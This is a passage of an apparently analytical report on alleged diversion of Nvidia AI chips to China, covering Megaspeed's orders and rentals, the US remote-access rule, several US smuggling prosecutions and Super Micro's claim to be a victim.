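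Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Despite those links, Nvidia needed no export licence to supply Aivres with its best chips, because a delivery inside the United States is not an export. Aivres generally needed no licence either for an honest sale to a Malaysian customer with no Chinese parent.

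The unit prices below come from dividing each total by the number of units.

| Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres | Units | Total | Price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 "computing modules", July 2025 | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers, another order | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
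| H200 servers, another order | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 |

With $136 million of components for the GB300 modules, these orders come to about $2.5 billion, the same order of magnitude as the purchases the New York Times described. The prices suggest that a "module" is a full rack of 72 chips and a server is the usual machine with eight. The server prices are well below the $400,000 per server assumed for Company-1 in the Super Micro case, where some of the servers held the newer B200. If Company-1 paid similar prices for its older models, more servers went to China than that assumption implies.

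The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, and some of its contracts closely match the orders to Aivres. One $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of the orders. Another, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Divided by 249 racks, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, the capacity of a GB300 rack at 16-bit precision. So Megaspeed seems to have ordered these machines to serve Alibaba. This is an inference from the matching numbers, and Reuters did not report that the contracts and orders were linked.

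They may also show where Megaspeed got the money. Thairath Online, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says the company imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining who had paid for it. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. That is slightly more than Speedmatrix's price for a GB300 rack before the extra components, so Apex, the customer, appears to have deposited roughly the full price of the hardware in advance.

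Several details point to renting rather than a disguised sale. The deposits were refundable, and the records include a $50 million refund. Apex signed monthly service agreements of around $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. The $445 million agreement is for less than the cost of the 2,248 servers, which would be odd for a resale but makes sense if Apex was renting them for part of their working life.

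Even so, a prosecutor could argue that a customer who finances specified machines and takes all their output for years has become their end user, in which case handing them over required a licence. The answer would depend on facts such as who owned the racks, whose engineers ran them, who could order them moved and what happened to them when the contract ended in March 2028. Published accounts of the records do not cover these facts.

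Alibaba says Apex never diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions. When news reports linked Alibaba to the Super Micro case, it also said it had never used restricted Nvidia chips in its own data centers. Renting chips in Megaspeed's data centers would be consistent with both statements.

Megaspeed's Singapore company also signed a $42 million supplement for 166 H800 units, a smaller purchase that is harder to explain. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and the United States barred its unlicensed sale to China in late 2023. A seller who received such an order from Singapore should have asked about it, although leftover stock could have been a bargain for any cloud company.

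### Comparing imports with data-center capacity

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed had imported with what seemed to be running in its known data centers. According to Cryptopolitan, the imports were worth billions of dollars and did not appear to match the hardware in those data centers. Company-1's false leases were allegedly meant to satisfy the same kind of comparison.

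The Reuters records allow a rough version of the same comparison. At about 10 kilowatts per server and 130 kilowatts per Blackwell rack, the orders in the table would draw just under 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL DC South, a Malaysian data-center company, for 96 megawatts over seven years at $897 million. In August it recorded a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for a further 100 megawatts. It also had leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, worth $122 million, $66 million and $53 million respectively.

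On paper, then, Megaspeed had arranged enough space for those orders, but perhaps not for everything it planned. The two Apex deposits cover up to 1,055 racks, which would draw about 137 megawatts, although both entries amend the same agreement and may count some racks twice. Leased buildings also may not be ready for use. Computility was to deliver its site in two phases during 2026, after Bloomberg's comparison.

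A gap between imports and visible capacity could therefore have innocent causes, and the records give some support to most of them:

- Megaspeed may have had sites that reporters did not know about. It dealt with at least five data-center companies in Malaysia alone, and a tenant in someone else's building need not put its name on the door.
- Servers may have been in storage until a building was ready. This was also the story told about the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, so an inspector would want to open the boxes.
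- Some equipment may have moved lawfully to another country. One Apex project, for 625 systems, was in Indonesia, and Megaspeed's Thai company was preparing 85 racks of GB200 servers for a data center in Bangkok.
- Trade data may count a machine twice. The records include a $44 million sale of 200 H200 servers within the Megaspeed group, and if such a sale crosses a border, the servers can appear as new imports.
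- The value of imports may include networking and cooling equipment, which adds to the bill without adding a single chip.

These explanations could account for a modest gap more easily than for one lasting years, because a customer with billions of dollars on deposit would want to know why it was not getting its computing power. To settle the matter, an investigator would have to trace each machine from the sellers' lists of serial numbers. The totals that journalists can obtain can help decide whether that work is worth doing.

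### What the site visits could establish

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says that BIS agents, working with Singaporean law enforcement, carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The statement does not give the result of the check, but it says the Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the visit evidently did not end the government's suspicions.

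Nvidia's public account was more reassuring. In October 2025 the company said that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites, that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud of a kind that US rules allowed. Megaspeed's $2 billion of purchases make "small" a surprising description. According to the joint statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, a month after Commerce asked it for sales records. Nvidia's October statement gave little indication that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, though it could have stopped as a precaution while believing that its customer was honest.

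The records also leave the effect of the "no sell" list unclear. Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 modules from Aivres is dated July 2025, the month after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. Aivres may never have delivered them, or the order may have predated its final paperwork. Nvidia's decision also may not have reached Aivres, or may not have covered sales by other firms. If the modules did arrive, Nvidia's refusal to sell had little effect, because the customer could go to a server maker instead.

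Nvidia has a commercial interest in what its site visits find, because Megaspeed is a major buyer of its chips. That is a reason to give more weight to inspectors who do not answer to Nvidia.

How much an inspection can establish depends largely on who chooses which servers to check. Suppose a fifth of a company's servers have gone to China. An inspector who picks 20 serial numbers at random from the sellers' lists and asks to see those machines has about a 1 percent chance of finding all 20 in place. If the company picks the building, the inspector may find every server there in place and learn nothing about the missing fifth. Nvidia has not published how its staff chose sites or whether they compared serial numbers.

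This kind of inspection cannot detect remote access, because a server looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. To learn where the users are, the visitors would need customer contracts, payment records and network logs, all of which the operator controls. Megaspeed's managers would have had little reason to hide its Chinese customers while renting to them was lawful, unless they had told suppliers something else.

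An inspection also cannot establish that servers will stay where the inspector saw them. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported claims by unnamed people that smugglers had set up data centers in other countries, let inspectors see the equipment, and then dismantled it and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched, but said it would follow up any tip. The report was not about Megaspeed, and it is weak evidence that the practice exists because prosecutors have not publicly confirmed it.

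Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A list of the chips in its server rooms would not show whether any were missing. To find missing chips, the lawyers would have to start with the serial numbers of the chips that Aivres and other suppliers delivered, and let someone outside Megaspeed compare the two lists.

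### Blackwell racks in Shanghai

The strongest physical lead so far comes from loan documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence.

The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes documents in which Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware at the site, including a GB300 rack identified by serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Another firm, Shanghai Kezhan, whose controlling parent is in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a finance-leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

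A borrower has a motive to exaggerate its collateral, so a description in a loan application does not prove that the machine exists. The claim about the GB300 rack is more credible because Bloomberg traced the serial number to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Freight companies routinely carry loads as heavy as a rack, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, although Jensen Huang once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle.

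None of this shows that Megaspeed shipped the equipment. Shuoyao calls its ties with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The GB300 order in Megaspeed's records was placed with Aivres, but the Shanghai rack came from Gigabyte, so the rack was probably not one of those 249. Megaspeed may have bought others that are missing from the published list, or a different buyer may have supplied Shuoyao. Gigabyte's sales records should show who first took delivery of the rack, and investigators could trace it from there.

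### Remote access and the law

Until November 2026 the EAR did not directly regulate remote access. They control the export of goods, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer to a new user within a country. A programmer in China who runs a job on a server in Malaysia does none of these things with the server. However, BIS warned in May 2025 guidance that a company might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

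This left the rules inconsistent, because Alibaba could not buy an H200 for a data center in Malaysia without a licence but could rent thousands there from someone else. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was meant to give BIS explicit power over such rentals. BIS then acted by regulation. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

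The November rule, which also introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, covers remote access worldwide. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the 2023 headquarters rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses in its chip controls, at one data center or across several that work as a single system. An H200 is rated at just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 servers. The 2,248 servers that seem to match one Apex contract would be more than twenty times the threshold.

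If a data center begins renting on this scale to Chinese companies after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence then. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not regard them as the same threat to national security.

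BIS says it treats renting like shipping because a Chinese company can train an advanced model on rented chips, and the model may then serve military or intelligence purposes. But renting is easier to control, because a data-center operator can cut off a remote customer the same day, while nobody in Washington or Singapore can switch off a server in Shanghai. Some companies that lose access to rented chips will also have a stronger motive to buy smuggled ones.

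Enforcement relies heavily on the data-center operator. Sellers must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, including indirect Chinese ownership, but they learn about later tenants mainly from the operator. A tenant's name does not always reveal who is behind it. The name "Apex Enterprise Solutions", for example, does not suggest a link to Alibaba. A dishonest operator could conceal a tenant more easily than a missing rack, because a visitor could see that a rack was gone but not who was renting the chips.

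The earlier rentals were not necessarily all lawful, and their legality may end up in dispute. Morrison Foerster says that BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments with Chinese remote users. If a court accepted a broad reading of the old rules, some contracts that companies regarded as ordinary cloud services could become evidence of violations. Those companies would argue that BIS needed a new regulation to cover such contracts.

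### The investigations as of December 2026

According to the joint statement of 17 November, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but did not allege that any had. They also said the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November.

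In the meantime, the Commerce Department took a quicker step, moving on 23 November to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Revell (2026) reported the move the same day in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Apex. Anyone supplying them with goods covered by the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The requirement applies to spare parts as well as new servers, but the listing does not remove the chips already in the companies' data centers.

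BIS can list a company without a trial. It based this decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not say that diversion had taken place. Alibaba says it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

*What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore is investigating suspected false declarations linked to server purchases. Such an offence would not require any chip to have reached China, because a buyer can lie to a supplier about who will use a server that never moves. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering Singapore, and that investigations continue. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that they were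 still open. Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its main data centers, has said only that it is monitoring compliance.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025, two months after the agents interviewed her. The company also says that it follows US and local law and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

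## American resellers and front buyers

Company-1 and Megaspeed bought servers as Asian customers, but prosecutors say the diverters in the Florida, Texas and California cases used American companies as the buyers. A sale from one American firm to another is not an export, so the seller needs no licence and files no export declaration. Those duties fall on the buyer when it ships the servers abroad, and it can lie about the shipment. The seller still breaks the law if it supplies chips knowing that the buyer will export them illegally, so its liability depends largely on what it knew. In a fourth prosecution, in Georgia, the defendants named Thai companies as the buyers, and an email from the seller records what its staff noticed.

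### A hardware company that found its customer odd

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a computer hardware company in California, saying he was acting for a company in Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certification that the servers were not going there. Prosecutors accuse him of planning with Matthew Kelly, of New York State, and Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, to send them to China through Thailand.

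English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024. That month, in emails about an upcoming compliance review, he asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, that American companies could not sell to customers with headquarters there, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. Someone at the seller evidently knew about the licence requirement for such customers, which had taken effect only two months earlier.

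In early February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. English returned in April, asked for 500 servers, and signed a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user. That deal also failed, but prosecutors have not explained why.

The seller did more than file the certificate, and neither order led to a completed sale. But it accepted $20 million before the review was complete, and the chip company made the only known attempt to find the end user. By April the seller had good reason to distrust English, whatever company he claimed to represent. Its staff may have taken his second certificate and then turned him away, but the public account is too brief to tell.

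The seller could not see the defendants' text messages. The Justice Department has since published them, and they are the main public evidence of what the defendants knew. In June 2023 Kelly wrote that "they" needed details of English's company, customers and revenue, and English answered that he had faked those details weeks before. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message that invited others to join the business and mentioned customers in China. Zheng told him to take China out because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people much the same, Zheng replied that nobody could use talk as evidence against them.

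Prosecutors filed the complaints on 20 March 2026, about two years after the second order. They have not said whether the seller or the chip company reported English, or how investigators obtained the messages. The charges are conspiracy to smuggle and conspiracy to violate export controls, neither of which requires a completed shipment.

### Earthmade: a real reseller with allegedly false papers

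A server maker that checked Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, would have found a computer business. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the company, based in City of Industry near Los Angeles, advertised a wide range of Supermicro-based servers, one Dell model and several Nvidia products. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 through countries including Malaysia and Singapore.

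*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) gives the fullest account of the indictment. Lui and his associates allegedly gave American manufacturers documents naming acceptable end users in countries for which no licence was needed. In January 2024 he ordered 27 servers from one manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and arranged with an associate to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers.

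The packing list for the 27 servers showed that they contained controlled chips. The alleged lie was about where the servers would end up, so an inspector who opened the boxes in Los Angeles would presumably have found what the list described.

In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The email is the strongest public evidence of diversion so far. It is odd that the sender told an official this in writing, but the official may have asked where the servers were. If the Malaysian government passed the information to American investigators at once, they had it two and a half years before the arrest, but prosecutors have not said what started their investigation.

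The manufacturers could at least see how much Earthmade was ordering. When Kovar's publication, CRN, phoned the company after the arrest, it reached a recording of a man's voice giving the name "Greg". That fits a very small firm, for which $300 million is a lot of business. But small resellers sometimes handle large orders for big customers, so the sensible next step was to contact the customer. The published accounts do not say whether any manufacturer did.

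Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Kovar calls them shipping companies, while the other account says only that they were involved in the shipments. A shipping company would be an unlikely end user for AI servers, so these payments might have revealed more. But the manufacturers may have seen only Earthmade's payments to them.

An FBI official alleges in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui sold the technology to "the Chinese government". This goes further than the summaries of the indictment, which mention only a buyer based in China. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. He had not yet appeared in court when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not named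 the manufacturers.

### Janford Realtor and its supplier

Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, had a property company's name but never took part in a property transaction. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled it. Prosecutors say they used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) divides the scheme into four exports:

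- The first two took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025.
- Another was to have been ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips, but law enforcement stopped it.
- Law enforcement also stopped an export of 50 H200 chips, which the government wants to confiscate.

More than $3.89 million allegedly came from China to pay for the hardware. In the Houston case, agents valued 85 A100s at about $663,000, or $7,800 each. At that price the 400 chips would have cost about $3.1 million, so the money would have covered the shipments that arrived but little of the cost of the ten supercomputers.

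Janford's name was one red flag that any supplier could see. A real-estate company has no obvious use for hundreds of data-center chips and probably nowhere to run them. The name alone does not prove an unlawful plan, because companies can change their line of business without changing their names. But it is reason to ask where the chips will go, and Janford could have answered only by showing that it had a real data center or by lying again.

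Prosecutors allege that one supplier, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, was part of the plan and supplied chips to Ho and others through his electronics company for illegal export. The indictment describes him as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). It does not name the distributor, but according to his LinkedIn profile, Raymond runs Bitworks, which advertises itself as a certified cloud partner for Nvidia systems. techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, a repost of a news report and not a strong source, puts Janford's payments to Raymond's company at nearly $2 million, about half of the money from China.

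Liaw and Chang allegedly had to get orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. A distributor's sole owner faces fewer internal checks because he can approve sales himself. His business also looks respectable to its suppliers. If they checked, they would find an authorised Nvidia dealer placing ordinary orders, and they might never learn about Janford.

Ho faces four counts of illegal export and Raymond two, which suggests that the government ties Raymond to only half of the shipments. Raymond also faces one count of smuggling, seven of money laundering and two of conspiracy. His lawyers could argue that he made ordinary domestic sales and did not control where the chips went next. The customer's name would help the prosecution, but a careless seller might also have ignored it. Messages telling him that the chips were going to China would be much stronger evidence. The Justice Department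 asserts that all the conspirators knew a licence was necessary, but it does not quote anything Raymond wrote or said.

The alleged false statements include fake contracts and lies about the destination. Ho and the others bought from other vendors too, but the published accounts do not identify those vendors or who sold them the ten supercomputers. The accounts also do not explain how investigators learned of the scheme in time to stop two of the exports. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa on a student visa. He and Li face fewer counts than Ho.

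### SANDKYAN: new labels in a New Jersey warehouse

In the Houston case, one buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million came from China to help pay for them.

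*Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (Click2Houston, 2025) calls Hao Global a shell company. The local US attorney said the company "had virtually no assets or resources" (quoted in Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, and Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both complaints, sworn by BIS agents, describe an unnamed Houston firm that matches Hao Global in location, dates and chips. The firm bought at least $60 million worth of chips from what the agents call a "U.S. global technology company". If that firm is Hao Global, up to $100 million worth of its chips may have come from other sellers, about whom nothing is public.

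Nvidia responded to the case by promising to work with the government against "second-hand smuggling", according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). That term does not fit the $60 million of purchases very well, because on 14 March 2025 the Houston firm arranged to collect chips from the technology company's own distribution center, which sounds like a sale of new stock.

Employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and an affiliated technology company in Shenzhen allegedly organised the wider scheme. They obtained chips through intermediaries and falsely said the goods were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips then went to American warehouses, where workers hid Nvidia's markings under labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that appears not to exist. New labels on the boxes described the contents as adapters.

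Gong allegedly hired these workers, whom the complaints call "engineers", and directed them through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One worker told agents that he had done the job four or five times and that Gong never explained its purpose. He suspected that "it was not a good thing" and had seen videos explaining that such products could not go to China. A seller with the same suspicion and knowledge would be close to wilful blindness.

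Lui allegedly lied about the buyer and the destination. The SANDKYAN labels also misstated the contents. A shipment labelled as adapters attracts less attention than one labelled as AI chips, but this lie is easier to expose, because anyone who opens the box and recognises an Nvidia board can see it.

Several firms handled the goods or had them on their premises. The complaints give most of them descriptions instead of names.

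| Firm | What it did | What its staff could have noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global technology company | Sold the Houston firm at least $60 million worth of chips | Very large orders from a firm with few resources, and collection by the buyer |
| US logistics company | Stored the goods and prepared them for trucking | Orders that did not describe the contents, visiting "engineers", and products marked Nvidia |
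| New York shipping company | Filed export declarations for "adapters" going to an air-freight facility near Toronto | Instructions from Hong Kong and an exporter whose address was a co-working space in Colorado |
| Massachusetts retailer | Sold 85 A100s to a Singapore company | A foreign buyer whose chips went to an office in Virginia |
| Yuan's IT company | Stored those 85 chips and supplied inspectors for other goods | A request to remove the Nvidia labels |
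| New Jersey import warehouse | Held the 85 chips before their planned export | An export shipment in a building that handled only imports |

The table describes what people could have seen, not what they understood. The shipping company's clerks, for instance, may have believed they were sending adapters. They declared that no licence was necessary and left the field for the product's export classification blank. O'Neill sees the blank field as a sign of concealment, but a forwarder normally gets the classification from its customer, so the omission may have begun with someone else.

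### How agents found the chips

The logistics company's representative helped expose the scheme. In an interview on 10 May 2025, the representative told BIS agents that 14 pallets were in the company's New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way, and gave them photographs of the "engineers" at work. The complaints do not show whether the representative or the government made the first contact. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling, and one of the workers told him it was for "export purposes".

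On 13 May agents took the goods away, and the people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. One of them offered him $1 million to return the goods, provided that inspectors could check the boxes first. Yuan allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May the inspectors counted 91 boards, each built to carry eight H200 chips, along with older equipment. The $1 million arrived in an account set up by the US government. The next morning three trucks came to collect the goods, and BIS agents arrived and formally detained equipment worth about $30.3 million.

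Yuan's colleagues then discussed who could pose as the lawful customer, according to Fox. One document in their group chat described a Colorado company in the story as a shell that would not survive close scrutiny by BIS. It also listed contracts and invoices that someone would still have to write. Yuan warned that the dates would not match and the changes would be obvious. Prosecutors present this as his part in preparing a false story. His lawyers might point out that he was objecting to it, but the quoted objection was that BIS would notice.

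An employee of Yuan's company was meanwhile helping the agents. On 28 May he reported that there were chips in the company's office, which were the 85 A100s listed in the table. A man linked to the Shenzhen company asked him to replace Nvidia's labels with others. Yuan allegedly rejected the false labels because they might cause problems, so the employee only removed the originals. He gave them to the agents, who followed the shipment to New Jersey and detained it in June. According to Fox, the employee received no money and sought no leniency for his help, although he was applying for permanent residency.

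### Pleas and rulings

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Their trial was due to start on 15 June, but Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date.

The delay came during a dispute over White House records. On the day prosecutors announced the case in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyers thought records of his deliberations might help prove a client innocent. In early June the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material and indicated he would dismiss the case if they did not.

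The judge withdrew his demand for White House records on 15 June, so prosecutors do not have to produce them for now, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The defence can still bring up the change in policy, but prosecutors say that the 2025 shipments needed licences at the time and that a later decision to allow some sales does not license them retroactively.

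The Houston judge was deciding what prosecutors had to give the defence and did not exclude any evidence. EconoTimes mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" among five federal cases but does not identify the case or the evidence. Its total of 14 defendants equals the three men in the Super Micro case plus the 11 people charged in these four, so the ruling probably belongs to one of these five cases. The ruling's effect is also unclear. An exclusion order limits what a jury may hear, but the government can continue if its other evidence is strong enough. If a defendant's knowledge is in dispute, losing a set of messages or an interview could decide the case.

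EconoTimes also mentions guilty pleas and judgments but does not match all of them to defendants, so the cases against some of the Florida and Georgia defendants may have progressed since prosecutors announced the charges.

### Which sellers knew?

Only the California hardware company in the Georgia case left a public record of its doubts. English allegedly tried to deceive it, and both sales failed. Prosecutors also portray the manufacturers that supplied Lui as deceived, and Singapore prosecutors portray suppliers the same way in a separate fraud case. But a false certificate shows only that someone lied to the manufacturers. If they never contacted the stated end users, some may also have been careless.

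Prosecutors accuse two men in the hardware trade of knowing about the diversion. They are Raymond, who supplied Janford, and Lui, who allegedly deceived his own suppliers. Nothing made public so far proves either accusation. Hsu has admitted his part in buying the chips and sending them on. Yuan is the only person prosecutors have charged from the firms that handled the Houston goods, and he denies the accusation.

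The public record contains almost nothing about the company that sold the Houston firm $60 million worth of chips. The seller may have received convincing documents about a data center, or its sales staff may have asked very little. The same uncertainty applies to Janford's other vendors and the Massachusetts retailer. The absence of charges does not clear them, since prosecutors may lack proof of what a salesperson knew, or may prefer to use the seller as a witness. Their customer files and internal emails would show what they asked before releasing the chips.

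## When the company is a victim and when it is a participant

A company knows things only through the people who work for it. When Super Micro calls itself the victim of its co-founder, it means that other people there, such as the chief executive and compliance staff, did not know what he was allegedly doing.

That distinction gives a company little protection under American criminal law. If an employee commits a federal crime in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the employer, a court can convict the employer too. A written policy against the conduct is no defence, although prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. The company can therefore be guilty even if the executive who committed the crime deceived its compliance department.

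### Dell and Super Micro in the Singapore fraud case

The Singapore authorities treat the server makers as victims of deception. In late February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Prosecutors later told the court that the transactions totaled about $390 million. According to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025), the law minister, K Shanmugam, said on 3 March that the accused had allegedly misled suppliers about who would use the servers. Dell and Super Micro made the servers, which went from Singapore to Malaysia.

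Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and he had asked the Malaysian and American governments for help finding out. He said only that the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips. No court had yet tried the accused men, and in May a judge adjourned the case until August to give the police more time.

These charges are weak evidence of what the suppliers knew. A buyer can defraud a company even if one of its salespeople suspects the truth, and Singapore's prosecutors did not need to find out what each salesperson thought. The police acted on an anonymous tip, not on a request from another government. The minister did not say who sent the tip, but if it came from someone at a supplier, that person was more alert than the charges imply.

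The suppliers' invoices would not have helped much, because a billing address in Singapore is very little evidence of where a server is. A senior Singaporean official said in February 2025 that Nvidia chips physically shipped to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, while Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there. Much of that gap is probably innocent, since large companies often pay through a regional office.

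Both server makers apparently had a warning by then. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report by The Information that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought. The report relied on one person close to the Commerce Department. Such a general request doesn't give a seller knowledge about any particular customer, but it makes a missing server harder to dismiss as a clerical error. The request also suggests that Nvidia took diversion seriously in private, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

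### Super Micro's case for being a victim

Super Micro began auditing Company-1, the customer in the American indictment, around the time of Nvidia's reported request. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips*, dates the first audit to late 2024 and reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out. During the stricter audit in August 2025, a Super Micro compliance worker was allegedly off site, enjoying entertainment that the customer paid for. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

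Neither employee necessarily knew that servers were missing. But in two audits of the same customer, the problem allegedly lay with the auditor. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its sales managers out of the choice of auditor and by sending more than one auditor.

Company-1 was also hard to overlook. It spent $99.7 million with Super Micro in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, making it the eleventh-largest customer. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers across 2024 and 2025, so roughly $2.4 billion of that must have come in the 18 months after June 2024, about 16 times the earlier rate. Orders on that scale affect sales forecasts and the allocation of scarce chips, so senior managers presumably knew the customer's name, but that doesn't show they knew about any diversion to China.

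Charles Liang, the chief executive and another co-founder, told investors in March 2026 that Super Micro was a victim. He has a reasonable case, because prosecutors have not charged the company and say the defendants set out to deceive its compliance staff, among others. Sun allegedly estimated that staging the warehouses would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel, and few audit programmes are designed to detect deception on that scale.

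### What the board's investigations found

Two independent Supermicro directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, opened an investigation in April 2026 with an outside law firm and a forensic accounting consultancy. The company announced the results on 20 August. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold export-controlled products to banned companies or individuals.

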